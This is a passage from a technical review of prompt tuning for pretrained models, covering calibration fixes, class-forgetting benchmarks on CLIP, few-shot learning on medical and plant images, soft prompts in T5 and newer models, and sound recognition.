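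Labelled images of the unseen classes do not solve the problem either, because no single temperature suits both the unseen and the base classes. When Wang and colleagues used such images to set CoOp's temperature, ECE fell from 13.84 to 7.56 on the unseen classes but rose from 2.95 to 13.05 on the base classes.

Wang and colleagues looked for a cause in the text vectors. After tuning with CoOp, the vectors of the base and unseen classes had moved apart, and the model was most overconfident about classes whose vectors lay far from the base classes. Their method, Distance-Aware Calibration (DAC), therefore reduces confidence for such classes. For each unseen class, it measures the average distance d to the five nearest base-class vectors, once in the tuned model and once in zero-shot CLIP. If the tuned model predicts that class, DAC multiplies all the scores for the image by

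γ = exp(−d_tuned) / exp(−d_zero-shot)

If tuning increases the distance from 0.5 to 0.8, then γ = exp(−0.3) = 0.74. With two classes whose logits differ by 2, this lowers the top class's probability from 88% to 81%. For base classes, γ is 1.

DAC needs only the class names and takes almost no extra time. Like any change of temperature, it does not change which class the model predicts, so it cannot improve mixed accuracy.

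The correction helps most where tuning had harmed calibration most. It halves CoOp's ECE on unseen classes but leaves it higher than zero-shot CLIP's. Among DTD predictions with a confidence of about 90%, CoOp's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 41.6 points before the correction and 11.4 after. For KgCoOp, whose class vectors stay near CLIP's, the average ECE hardly changes.

### Correcting confidence during tuning

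*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* adds two terms to the training loss, one for each problem. The first uses the margin m, the difference between the score of the correct class and the highest score of any other class:

L_margin = −α · mean(m) + β · variance(m)

Larger margins make the model more confident about base classes, and a smaller variance discourages extreme confidence on individual images. With α = β = 1, two images with margins of 1 and 5 have a mean margin of 3 and a variance of 4, so the loss is −3 + 4 = 1. If both margins are 3, the mean is the same but the variance is 0, so the loss is −3.

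This term can make things worse on unseen classes by increasing the lead of a wrong answer. The second term, moment matching, is meant to prevent this by keeping the overall arrangement of the class vectors similar to CLIP's:

L_moment = ‖μ − μ_CLIP‖² + ‖Σ − Σ_CLIP‖²

μ is the mean of the class vectors and Σ their covariance matrix, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. This is looser than KgCoOp's penalty, because individual vectors can move as long as the mean and the spread stay the same.

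Both terms use only the labelled base images and their class names. The average ECE over the eleven datasets changed as follows:

| Method | Base, before → after | Unseen, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 6.35 → 2.93 | 12.45 → 4.79 |
| MaPLe | 3.19 → 2.78 | 5.76 → 4.23 |
| KgCoOp | 6.02 → 5.47 | 3.71 → 3.33 |

Calibration improves on both base and unseen classes for all three methods, whereas temperature scaling usually fails to improve both. For PromptSRC, on the ten datasets other than ImageNet, ECE fell from 4.26 to 3.04 on base classes and from 4.57 to 3.80 on unseen ones. DAC does about as well on those unseen classes (3.81) and needs no retraining.

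CoOp's improvement on base classes is doubtful. FGVCAircraft, where ECE fell from 25.70 to 4.96, accounts for 55% of that improvement, and calibration worsened on five of the eleven datasets. Wang and colleagues measured an ECE of 5.56 for CoOp on FGVCAircraft's base classes and 2.95 on average, so their unmodified CoOp was already as well calibrated as the new method. The improvement on unseen classes is more convincing because both papers found a large calibration error there.

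Moment matching seems to account for most of the reduction in expected calibration error (ECE) on unseen classes. In an experiment with MaPLe on ten datasets, the paper reports an average ECE of 5.09 for the margin term alone, but its ten separate results average 6.15, the same as MaPLe without either term. Adding moment matching lowers the average to 4.48.

Average accuracy changes little, but accuracy on individual datasets can fall a lot. With both terms, MaPLe's average accuracy on unseen classes stays at about 75%, while its accuracy on EuroSAT's unseen classes falls from 75.90% to 67.60%.

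Calibration is less of a problem for MaPLe when the image style changes. MaPLe's average ECE on the four ImageNet variants is about 3.2, and the new terms reduce it to 2.8.

A newer method, *M-PFT* (2026), also uses margins but defines them by angles. On SigLIP, another model that matches images with text, it lowered ECE on unseen classes from 4.31 to 3.69 at similar accuracy. The combination of margins and moment matching lowered it only to 4.30, so that combination's benefit may not carry over to other pretrained models.

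## What happens on classes and image types that the pretrained model hardly knows?

The "unseen" classes are absent from tuning, but CLIP's pretraining data probably included most of them. The data are private, so outsiders cannot check, but zero-shot CLIP correctly classifies 78% of images from the "unseen" half of Flowers102 using only the species names. That would be very unlikely if its pretraining data had not paired those names with pictures. High accuracy on such classes may therefore show only that tuning preserved what CLIP had already learned. To find out what prompts can learn from scratch, researchers have removed classes from CLIP or used images that were probably rare in its data, such as X-rays. Prompt tuning works badly on the removed classes. It helps on the rare image types, but usually less than changing the image encoder's weights.

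### Removing classes from CLIP

The ideal test would retrain CLIP without a dataset's classes, but that needs the private data and a great deal of computation. In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri instead shrank the weights that matter most for those classes. For each weight θᵢ, they measured how strongly the classification loss reacts to it, using the average squared gradient. They did this once on the dataset to forget (Fᵢ) and once on three or four datasets to keep (Rᵢ). The damping rule is

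θᵢ → min(λRᵢ / Fᵢ, 1) · θᵢ, if Fᵢ > αRᵢ

and all other weights stay the same. With α = 10 and λ = 1, for example, a weight with Fᵢ = 20 and Rᵢ = 1 shrinks to a twentieth of its value, while a weight that matters equally for both groups of datasets does not change.

Kravets and colleagues did this separately for seven datasets, including Flowers102, FGVCAircraft and collections of dogs and birds. Zero-shot accuracy on the forgotten dataset fell to 3.5% on average, while accuracy on five other datasets, which they had not used as data to forget or to retain, fell by less than 3%. They then trained thirteen existing few-shot methods on labelled images of the forgotten classes. As in the ordinary few-shot test, every class had training images, but CLIP no longer recognised the classes.

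Averaged over all datasets and numbers of shots, CoOp fell from 71.4% with the original CLIP to 15.4% with the damped one. PromptSRC fell from 74.7% to 20.1%, and CLIP-LoRA from 74.9% to 19.2%. More training images helped only slowly:

| Method, on damped CLIP | 1 shot | 4 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 8.1 | 15.7 | 22.0 |
| CoCoOp | 3.9 | 5.7 | 11.2 |
| KgCoOp | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.9 |
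| MaPLe | 3.2 | 6.3 | 14.6 |
| PromptSRC | 11.2 | 19.8 | 29.2 |
| CLIP-LoRA | 7.9 | 19.0 | 30.4 |
| SEPRES | 32.7 | 58.2 | 76.9 |

KgCoOp does worse than CoOp on these classes and image types, probably because its penalty keeps the class vectors close to the pretrained model's, which represent the classes poorly.

SEPRES is the researchers' own method. It builds on SEP, which puts learned prompts into both encoders and mixes them with CLIP's most active internal vectors. SEPRES then adds a learned offset to each class vector that comes out of the text encoder:

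W_SEPRES = W_SEP + 0.1 · Y

The offset Y has one row of 512 numbers per class and starts at zero. TaskRes uses the same kind of offset. With the original CLIP, SEPRES averages 75.4%, slightly more than CLIP-LoRA, so the offsets do no harm when CLIP already recognises the classes.

### What can a prompt store?

All classes share CoOp's context vectors, so the vectors have no separate place to record what a beagle looks like. That information has to come from the text encoder's output for the word "beagle". MaPLe and PromptSRC have more prompts, in more layers, but all classes share those too.

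Y gives each class its own 512 numbers, so training can move a class vector directly towards that class's images, regardless of how the text encoder represents the class name. For the 102 classes of Flowers102, this adds 52,224 numbers, compared with 2,048 for four CoOp context vectors. But a row of Y helps only a class with training images, so SEPRES's gain in this test does not carry over to classes without examples.

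The offsets are not enough by themselves. Averaged over all shot counts, SEP alone reached 21.5%, the offsets alone 11.5%, and the two together 56.4%. (The ablation table swaps the first two figures, but the paper's main results give 21.5% for SEP.) It is unclear why the combination works so much better, but perhaps the prompts in the image encoder make the classes easier to separate, and the offsets then give each class a suitable vector.

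### Is a forgotten class like a new one?

Damping might also destroy features that a truly new class could have used. The results on individual datasets, here with 16 shots, suggest that something like this happened:

| Method, on damped CLIP | Caltech101 | Flowers102 | UCF101 | FGVCAircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 17.3 | 48.0 | 16.2 | 20.2 |
| PromptSRC | 18.2 | 50.0 | 17.0 | 41.7 |
| CLIP-LoRA | 18.0 | 50.0 | 17.1 | 46.1 |
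| TaskRes | 59.8 | 15.9 | 28.4 | 3.3 |
| SEPRES | 94.8 | 97.6 | 80.8 | 48.0 |

On the first three datasets, CoOp, PromptSRC and CLIP-LoRA stop at almost the same accuracy, although they train very different parts of the model. One explanation is that the damped text encoder gives many class names nearly identical vectors. Methods that rely on this encoder would be unable to tell those classes apart, however well they adapted to the images. SEPRES and TaskRes can separate these classes with their offsets, and both exceed the other three methods' accuracy on Caltech101 and UCF101. This explanation is only an inference from the scores, but comparing the damped text vectors would test it directly.

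If it is right, the test is harder than classifying a new class, because the name of a new disease would probably still get its own vector, even if that vector contained little information about the disease's appearance. The results on FGVCAircraft show no such common limit. CLIP-LoRA reaches 46.1% there, not far below the 54.7% that Zanella and Ben Ayed found with the original CLIP.

Kravets and colleagues checked their method by training small CLIP models from scratch on ImageNet. For one set of models, they left out all dogs, all birds or all vehicles. They trained another model on every class and then damped the same groups. The 16-shot averages over the three groups were:

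| Method | Classes left out of pretraining | Classes damped afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| PromptSRC | 10.0 | 11.9 |
| CLIP-LoRA | 13.6 | 15.4 |
| SEP | 17.3 | 15.3 |
| TaskRes | 8.8 | 16.4 |
| SEPRES | 24.0 | 41.8 |

CoOp, PromptSRC, CLIP-LoRA and SEP score about the same whether classes are damped or left out, which supports using damping as a substitute. TaskRes and SEPRES score much higher when classes are damped. The damped model evidently retains some information about how the classes look, which per-class offsets can recover. SEPRES's 76.9% with the full CLIP therefore probably overstates how well it would do on classes missing from CLIP's pretraining data.

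The check is weaker evidence of whether the full CLIP would struggle as badly with a new class. The small models learned from ImageNet alone and classify only about half of the images from the remaining classes correctly. CLIP learned from far more varied data and may have many features that suit a new class. Two very low scores can also be similar only because both models are poor.

Plant diseases are a real example. *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition* (Ye, Zhou and Zou, 2026) reports that zero-shot CLIP is only 10.1% accurate on PlantVillage, a dataset with 38 classes of healthy and diseased leaves. With 16 images per class, CoOp reaches 79.7%, compared with its average of 22.0% on damped classes. CLIP may match disease names to pictures badly and still have image features that distinguish the leaves, so low zero-shot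 accuracy does not rule out large gains from prompt tuning.

Many users will never face the situation that damping imitates. Someone sorting photographs of dishes, pets or cars can rely on what CLIP already knows, and the ordinary benchmarks are a reasonable guide to how well a prompt will use it. Kravets and colleagues similarly expect existing methods to cope with the latest dress styles, because CLIP has learned related concepts, but not necessarily with emerging diseases or new kinds of harmful AI-generated content. Their results are a good reason to compare prompts, in these harder cases, with a method that learns something separate for each class.

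### Medical, farm and satellite images

Cross-domain few-shot learning means learning from a few labelled images of an unusual type. The training images come from the new dataset itself, unlike when a prompt trained on ImageNet is used on another dataset. In the usual test, the model trains on one or five images from each of five randomly drawn classes, then classifies other images of those classes. Researchers repeat this hundreds of times with new draws. Random guessing would give 20% accuracy.

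Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Discriminability Trap in Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning*, compared several methods on crop diseases, satellite images (EuroSAT), skin lesions and chest X-rays. With five images per class and the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, accuracy was:

| Method | Crop disease | Satellite | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 93.3 | 85.9 | 45.8 | 23.4 | 62.1 |
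| PromptSRC | 90.0 | 86.5 | 46.1 | 23.5 | 61.5 |
| MaPLe | 93.5 | 89.0 | 48.4 | 23.0 | 63.5 |
| LoRA, image encoder only | 95.9 | 93.3 | 52.2 | 24.6 | 66.5 |
| The same with their method | 96.6 | 94.1 | 56.1 | 26.6 | 68.4 |

LoRA beats the three prompt methods on all four datasets. With one image per class, it averages 56.1%, compared with 53.1% for MaPLe, 51.8% for CoOp and 50.7% for PromptSRC. CoOp is weak here because it cannot change the image vectors, and CLIP's pretraining rarely required the model to distinguish one skin lesion from another.

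PromptSRC does worse than CoOp on average across these four datasets, although it leads by more than four points on the usual eleven datasets with one or four images per class. Its constraint keeps the tuned model close to CLIP's predictions, which are unreliable for diseases. PromptSRC is 3.3 points worse than CoOp on the crop images but slightly better on the other three datasets.

The size of LoRA's advantage over deep prompts is less certain. *Improving CLIP Adaptation by Breaking Tail Alignment* (Yi, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 60.3% for CoOp, 65.5% for MaPLe and 66.0% for LoRA on the same five-shot test. MaPLe trails LoRA by half a point here, but by three points in the other paper. CoOp trails LoRA by at least four points in both, so adapting the image encoder seems to matter more than whether a method does it with prompts or low-rank updates.

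On chest X-rays, no method in the table is much better than guessing. Yi and colleagues report that ReCIT, which starts from an image-only model and first trains on a separate labelled dataset, reaches 28.9% with five images per class. This beats every CLIP method in the table, so CLIP's knowledge of language seems to help little with these images.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues used a wider range of images in *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning via Multi-View Collaborative Optimization with Vision-Language Models*. They argue that the usual eleven datasets overlap too much with CLIP's pretraining data and propose seven others, covering skin diseases, tissue samples, eye scans, satellite images, steel defects, crop pests and galaxies. Their method, CoMuCo, makes two copies of the last part of CLIP's image encoder. It retrains only the final layer in one copy and several layers in the other, then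 combines their predictions with those of the original CLIP. Penalties keep each copy close to CLIP and the two copies close to each other.

With ViT-B/16, CoMuCo's average over the seven datasets is 2.0 to 3.6 points higher than that of the best competing method, depending on the number of images. The competitors include CoOp, MaPLe and TCP. With 8 or 16 images per class, CoMuCo with ResNet-50 matches MaPLe with the stronger ViT-B/16 encoder. CoMuCo's lead also depends on the type of image. With ViT-B/16 and 16 images per class, it beats the best competitor by 1.1 points on ImageNet and 4.8 on crop pests.

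### Why tuning can go wrong on unfamiliar images

When a model is tuned on unfamiliar images, cross-entropy pulls each image vector towards the text vector of its own class and away from the others, which also makes images of the same class cluster together. Zhang and colleagues argue that this clustering lowers the loss without properly matching images to text, and that the mismatch is the main problem for such images. As evidence, they report that adding a loss that directly rewards clustering reduced accuracy on all four datasets, for example from 24.6% to 23.2% on chest X-rays.

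Their remedy adds two terms to the loss for the first 150 of 250 epochs:

L = cross-entropy + 0.1 · L_random + 3 · L_relation

L_random has the model classify each image using vectors of randomly chosen training images in place of class vectors, which disturbs the clusters. L_relation gradually pulls the similarities between images towards the similarities between their class names. If CLIP's text encoder places two diseases close together, their images should end up close together too.

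The remedy works, but perhaps not only because it blocks the clustering shortcut. Zhang and colleagues also tried subtracting the clustering loss, which should help if clustering is the problem, but average accuracy with one image per class fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while L_random raised it to 57.6%. L_random brought no gain when used only in the last 150 epochs, so it may work partly by limiting overfitting in general early in training. The full method also raises CLIP-LoRA's 16-shot average on the usual eleven datasets from 83.0% to 84.0%. On Food101 the gain is 3.5 points, which lifts CLIP-LoRA above zero-shot CLIP.

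Yi and colleagues focus on parts of the image that have little to do with any class. ViT-B/16 divides an image into 196 patches. In each layer, their method, ATHA, compares every patch's vector v with the class text vectors and changes the most and least similar 10%:

v → v + αt₊ for the most similar patches

v → v − βt₋ for the least similar patches

Here t₊ is the text vector closest to the patch and t₋ is the one furthest from it. Each layer has its own learned α and β, so ATHA adds only a couple of dozen numbers. The idea is that patches of plain skin or background contain nothing useful to match to a disease name, so forcing a match would only make the model memorise the training images.

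With LoRA and five images per class, changing only the least similar patches raised the average from 66.0% to 67.5%, and changing both groups raised it to 68.5%. Skin lesions gained most, from 51.1% to 56.4%. To support their explanation, Yi and colleagues show that ordinary tuning makes the model's features for the new images much less similar to its features for familiar ones, and that ATHA partly reverses this. But useful adaptation would also reduce that similarity, as they acknowledge, so this is only indirect evidence of memorisation.

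Both methods also improve prompts, though by less than they improve LoRA. In the five-shot tests, L_random and L_relation add 0.5 points to CoOp, 1.3 to MaPLe and 1.9 to LoRA. ATHA adds 1.7, 2.1 and 2.5 points to the same three. The two papers share several authors and four datasets, so a test by another group would be useful.

### From the laboratory to the field

A prompt for plant diseases can work well on one kind of photograph and badly on another. PlantVillage shows single leaves against plain backgrounds. PlantDoc, another dataset, shows plants in natural surroundings, with varied lighting and viewpoints. Ye and colleagues trained on 16 PlantVillage images per class and tested on both, using the 21 classes that the datasets share for the field test. They repeated this with ten different training sets. The average accuracies with ViT-B/16 were:

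| Method | Laboratory images, 38 classes | Field images, 21 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 10.12 | 33.79 |
| PLOT++ | 88.14 | 37.40 |
| CoOp | 79.71 | 42.15 |
| CoCoOp | 49.83 | 45.25 |
| KgCoOp | 44.33 | 47.61 |
| 2SFS | 88.73 | 45.69 |
| 2SFS-SCL (their method) | 89.45 | 49.58 |

The size of the drop means little because the two columns use different numbers of classes. The ranking of the methods is more informative, and for the four prompt methods it reverses completely between laboratory and field images. PLOT++ and CoOp fit the laboratory images best but do worst in the field, where KgCoOp leads, presumably because its penalty stops it from relying on the plain backgrounds. All four still beat zero-shot CLIP on field images, so they do learn something about the diseases from the laboratory photographs.

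KgCoOp beats CoOp by 66.0% to 55.6% on 13 classes from various crops other than tomato, but loses by 28.6% to 33.7% on eight classes of tomato leaves. When the classes cover several crops, a model can rule out many answers by recognising the plant, which CLIP can probably do already. This doesn't help to tell tomato leaves apart, so the model has to recognise the disease, and staying close to CLIP helps less.

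2SFS-SCL adds symptom descriptions and a score based on individual image patches to the two-stage training of 2SFS. It scores patches because a small spot may be the only sign of disease. Part of the text comes from agricultural guides, and GPT-5.5 wrote the rest to explain how similar diseases differ. With the larger ViT-L/14, these additions raise accuracy on laboratory images by 7.8 points with one image per class, but by only 1.8 points with 16, when the images provide more of the information. In the field, ViT-L/14 reaches only 57.0% accuracy with 16 laboratory images per class.

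## Do the findings hold for other pretrained models, including language models?

Almost all the results so far come from CLIP. In experiments with newer image-text models and with audio models, prompts tuned without constraints also usually lose accuracy on unseen classes. In the best-known result for language models, tuned prompts often generalised better than full fine-tuning. This doesn't contradict the other results, because the comparison was not with the untuned model.

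### Soft prompts in a text model

In language models, researchers call a learned prompt a soft prompt. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, tested soft prompts on T5, a Google model that reads one text and writes another. T5 first turns the n tokens of the input (words or parts of words) into an n × e matrix X, with one embedding of length e per token. A prompt of p vectors is a p × e matrix P. T5 processes the two as one sequence, with the prompt first, and the loss is

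L(P) = −log p(Y | [P; X])

where Y is the correct output text. Gradient descent changes only P. In the largest T5, which has 11 billion parameters, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the default prompt of 100 vectors has about 410,000.

On a benchmark of eight English-language tasks, soft prompts did worse than full fine-tuning in smaller versions of T5 but matched it in the largest. These experiments trained on full labelled datasets, whereas the CLIP experiments used only a few examples per class.

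CoOp builds its classifier from class names, so it can accept new ones. A soft prompt for T5 is trained for a task, such as finding the answer to a question in a passage. The natural way to test its generalisation is to try the same task on a different kind of text, which is closer to testing domain generalisation than to testing unseen classes.

### From one text dataset to another

Lester and colleagues trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested on six other question-answering datasets without further training. The scores are F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one:

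| Test dataset | Source of the text | Full fine-tuning | Soft prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (used for training) | Wikipedia | 94.9 | 94.8 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | Biomedicine | 77.9 | 79.1 | +1.2 |
| RACE | Exams | 59.8 | 60.7 | +0.9 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC | Films | 68.9 | 67.7 | −1.2 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 | −1.8 |

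The soft prompt leads by two points on average over the six new datasets, but that lead comes entirely from TextbookQA. Over the other five, full fine-tuning is 0.1 points ahead on average. The TextbookQA result is probably not due to chance, since scores there varied by only about three points between runs.

The second test used two paraphrase detection datasets. QQP asks whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates, and MRPC asks whether two sentences from news articles mean the same thing. After training on QQP, the soft prompt classified 76.3% of MRPC pairs correctly and the fine-tuned model 73.1%. After training on MRPC, the fine-tuned model was nearly as accurate on QQP as the soft prompt (74.9% against 75.4%) and had the higher F1 score (70.9 against 69.7).

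Lester and colleagues suggest that a frozen model keeps its general understanding of language, and that a prompt has too little capacity to memorise the quirks of one dataset. They report larger gains where the text differs more from Wikipedia. The TextbookQA result fits this pattern, but the pattern doesn't always hold, since the prompt did worse on DuoRC's texts about films.

### Why the two findings are compatible

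Suppose that, on some new data, an untuned model scores 70%, a tuned prompt 66% and a fully fine-tuned model 60%. The prompt is six points better than fine-tuning but four points worse than no tuning. Prompts will therefore look robust in a paper that compares them only with fine-tuning, and poor at generalising in one that compares them only with the untuned model.

CLIP researchers compare tuned prompts with the untuned model because zero-shot CLIP is already a good classifier. Untuned T5 is a much weaker baseline. It was pretrained to fill in missing pieces of text, and even after further training on ordinary text, it performed far worse with hand-written prompts than GPT-3 models of similar size.

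The T5 tests also cover a different kind of shift. They do not include new class names, which is where tuned prompts mainly lose to zero-shot CLIP. When only the style of the images changes, tuned prompts beat zero-shot CLIP too, and CoOp does so by 2.1 points on the ImageNet variants.

On unseen classes, prompting CLIP is less clearly better than changing its weights. Farina and colleagues list results in which CLIP-LoRA does slightly worse on these classes than independent deep prompts but better than CoOp. This differs somewhat from the T5 comparison, because LoRA changes the weights much less than full fine-tuning does.

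### Soft prompts in current models

The 2021 result from Lester and colleagues, who used T5, is still a standard reference. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a review of ways to adapt language models, rates soft prompts as good for generalisation and cites that result as evidence. T5 is several generations old, so the rating may not apply to current models.

*PAFT* (2025), which introduces a way to fine-tune language models for varied instructions, argues that models with soft prompts are very sensitive to another kind of shift, changes in the wording of the prompt. A soft prompt could therefore work on a new subject and still fail when a user phrases the request differently.

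*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tests soft prompts in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text and produces text. The model must find and label objects in 20 unusual image collections, such as aerial and industrial photographs, with ten labelled images for each. Adding one to three learned vectors between the image and the text raised the average score (mean average precision, out of 100) from 10.8 to 14.2. The best of six LoRA versions also reached 14.2, with about 24,000 times as many trained parameters. A detector built for this task and fine-tuned on the same images reached 35.7.

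This is a few-shot test, since the tuning and test images come from the same collection. The paper also tests the models on general questions about images, where the LoRA version that matched the prompt lost 35% of the original model's accuracy and the soft prompt lost none. But the researchers removed the prompt before asking those questions and left the LoRA update in place, so the result doesn't show how well a tuned prompt generalises. A user who stores a LoRA update separately can switch it off too.

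Soft prompts can also harm a model on the task they were meant to improve. On a set of 50 rare object classes, a prompt of one learned vector raised the score from 22.4 to 25.7, but a prompt of three lowered it to 20.7. With another model, Gemma-4-12B, the researchers chose the settings on a held-out part of the few labelled images, which was too small to show reliably which settings would work. The chosen prompts beat no prompt by an average of 11.0 points on those images but only 0.8 on the test images, and they did worse than no prompt on three of eight datasets.

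### Newer image-text models

Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, reran three prompt methods on newer models of about the same size as CLIP ViT-B/16. SigLIP is a Google model and PE-Core comes from Meta. They used the standard split with 16 images per base class. The table sets their results beside the published ones for CLIP:

| Method | Model | Base | Unseen | Unseen, zero-shot | Change on unseen |
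|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | CLIP | 82.7 | 63.2 | 74.2 | −11.0 |
| CoOp | SigLIP | 82.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 | −1.0 |
| CoOp | PE-Core | 89.2 | 81.3 | 85.8 | −4.5 |
| KgCoOp | CLIP | 80.7 | 73.6 | 74.2 | −0.6 |
| KgCoOp | PE-Core | 88.6 | 86.8 | 85.8 | +1.0 |
| PromptSRC | CLIP | 84.3 | 76.1 | 74.2 | +1.9 |
| PromptSRC | PE-Core | 90.2 | 86.3 | 85.8 | +0.5 |

The main pattern from CLIP holds. CoOp falls below zero-shot accuracy on all three models, while the two methods that stay close to the frozen model exceed it on PE-Core.

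It is less clear whether CoOp damages stronger models less. On CLIP, it loses only about 4.5 points when it trains for ten epochs, the same as on PE-Core. CoOp may lose little on SigLIP partly because it learned less there. Its base accuracy is no higher than on CLIP, even though SigLIP is the better model.

The PromptSRC result on PE-Core is also fragile. With the learning rate that Khattak and colleagues chose for CLIP, training often collapsed and the model's accuracy fell to chance. Bensaid and colleagues repeated each collapsed run once and excluded 14 that collapsed again, so the average in the table uses only one valid seed.

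The accuracy gap between base and unseen classes usually shrinks as the pretrained model's zero-shot accuracy rises. From CLIP to PE-Core, it falls from 19.5 to 7.9 points for CoOp, from 7.1 to 1.8 for KgCoOp and from 8.2 to 3.9 for PromptSRC. SigLIP is an exception because it has a smaller gap than PE-Core despite lower zero-shot accuracy. However, the change from zero-shot accuracy after prompt tuning is a better measure of harm, and it does not improve steadily.

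The results for 2SFS, the method that tunes CLIP briefly and then trains a classifier for the base classes, show the difference between the two measures. Farina and colleagues ran it with three versions of CLIP:

| Encoder | Unseen, zero-shot | Base, 2SFS | Unseen, 2SFS | Gap | Change on unseen | Change without EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 71.7 | 82.3 | 71.2 | 11.1 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
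| ViT-B/16 | 74.2 | 85.6 | 75.5 | 10.1 | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 80.1 | 89.1 | 79.6 | 9.4 | −0.4 | +1.3 |

The gap shrinks as the encoder improves, but the change in accuracy on unseen classes rises and then falls. The fall comes from EuroSAT, where 2SFS lowers ViT-L/14's accuracy on unseen classes from 82.9% zero-shot to 64.7%. On the other ten datasets, tuning helps the stronger encoders slightly more. Tuning can therefore reduce accuracy on unseen classes even when zero-shot accuracy is high.

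Khattak and colleagues tested PromptSRC on EVA-CLIP, a model with improved pretraining. PromptSRC and independent deep prompts both reached 86.3% on base classes, but PromptSRC reached 78.7% on unseen classes, compared with 75.0% for independent deep prompts. This 3.7-point gain is close to the 4.3 points on the original CLIP, but more than 40% of the EVA-CLIP gain comes from EuroSAT. Over the other ten datasets, PromptSRC gains 2.2 points on EVA-CLIP and 4.1 on CLIP. Most of that difference comes from FGVCAircraft, where it gains 12.6 points on CLIP and nothing on EVA-CLIP. Their results do not include zero-shot EVA-CLIP, so it is unclear whether either method improves on the untuned model.

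### How much does the prompt still matter?

Choosing a better pretrained model can matter more than tuning. Zero-shot PE-Core averages 79.7% accuracy on the eleven datasets when classifying among all the classes in each, while CLIP needs CoOp tuning with 16 images per class to reach 80.0%.

Bensaid and colleagues also ask how many labelled images a class name is worth. They treat each image vector as a noisy observation of its class's true mean, with variance σ², and the text vector t as another, with variance τ². For n images with average x̄, the best estimate of the mean is

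(n x̄ + κt) / (n + κ), where κ = σ² / τ²

The name therefore counts as κ extra images. The best κ on validation images was 4 for CLIP and SigLIP and 8 for PE-Core. With four images per class, the name would get half the weight on CLIP and two thirds on PE-Core. This may help explain why staying close to the text-based classifier still helps on a newer model.

TASP trains a linear classifier on frozen image vectors and treats each class name as additional training data. On PE-Core, using TASP for base classes and zero-shot classification for unseen ones gives an H of 87.8, compared with 87.7 for KgCoOp and 88.2 for PromptSRC. Like 2SFS, this approach requires knowing whether an image belongs to a base or an unseen class. It also leaves accuracy on unseen classes unchanged, whereas KgCoOp raises it by a point.

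Stronger models also lose less accuracy when the style of the images changes. TASP classifiers trained on 16 images per ImageNet class gave these results:

| Model | ImageNet | Four variants | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 72.1 | 58.5 | 13.6 |
| SigLIP | 78.3 | 67.1 | 11.2 |
| PE-Core | 79.7 | 70.3 | 9.4 |
| PE-Core-L (larger) | 84.7 | 82.8 | 1.9 |

These are linear classifiers, so prompts might behave differently. But the 24-point difference between CLIP and PE-Core-L on the variants is several times the gain from any prompt method on CLIP.

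### Sound recognition

In *ZEBRA*, Hanif and Yaqub (2026) found the same loss on unseen classes in sound recognition. They used the audio and text encoders of Pengi, a model that can classify recordings the way CLIP classifies images. The hand-written prompt was "This is a recording of {class}". They tuned CoOp and CoCoOp on 16 recordings per base class from eleven datasets covering musical instruments, emotions in speech, city sounds and other subjects.

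Their method, ZEBRA, gives each class the average of its zero-shot score and its score from the tuned prompt:

s = 0.5 · s_zero-shot + 0.5 · s_tuned

Suppose that a recording of rain gets zero-shot scores of 6 for "rain" and 3 for "wind", and that the tuned prompt gives 4 and 6. The averages are 5 and 4.5, so the model still answers "rain". ZEBRA mixes the scores in this way during both training and testing. It also changes the loss to

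L = cross-entropy − 0.05 · H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the mixed prediction. This rewards less confident predictions, the opposite of test-time prompt tuning. The averages over the eleven datasets were:

| Method | Base | Unseen | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 53.5 | 55.2 | 54.3 |
| CoOp | 79.8 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| CoCoOp | 82.1 | 50.4 | 62.5 |
| CoOp with ZEBRA | 80.2 | 59.4 | 68.2 |
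| CoCoOp with ZEBRA | 81.8 | 59.5 | 68.9 |

CoOp does worse than zero-shot classification on the unseen classes of eight datasets. On UrbanSound8K, a collection of city sounds, its accuracy falls from 67.6% to 36.1%, and ZEBRA raises it to 65.9%.

Nearly all of the improvement comes from averaging the tuned and zero-shot scores. CoOp with ZEBRA reaches 58.8% on unseen classes without the entropy term, while CoOp with only the entropy term reaches 48.1%. CoOp does not change the audio vectors, so averaging the scores is equivalent to averaging the two sets of class vectors. ManiPT does something similar for CLIP.

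ZEBRA's advantage over CoOp is large and appears on nine of the eleven datasets, but its advantage over zero-shot classification is much less certain. ZEBRA with CoOp beats zero-shot classification by an average of 4.2 points, but most of that average comes from a 39-point gain on Beijing-Opera, a dataset of instrument sounds. The zero-shot score there is 43.48%, or 10 out of 23, so the test set is probably tiny. Over the other ten datasets, the average advantage is 0.7 points, and on four of them ZEBRA is still less accurate than the untuned model.
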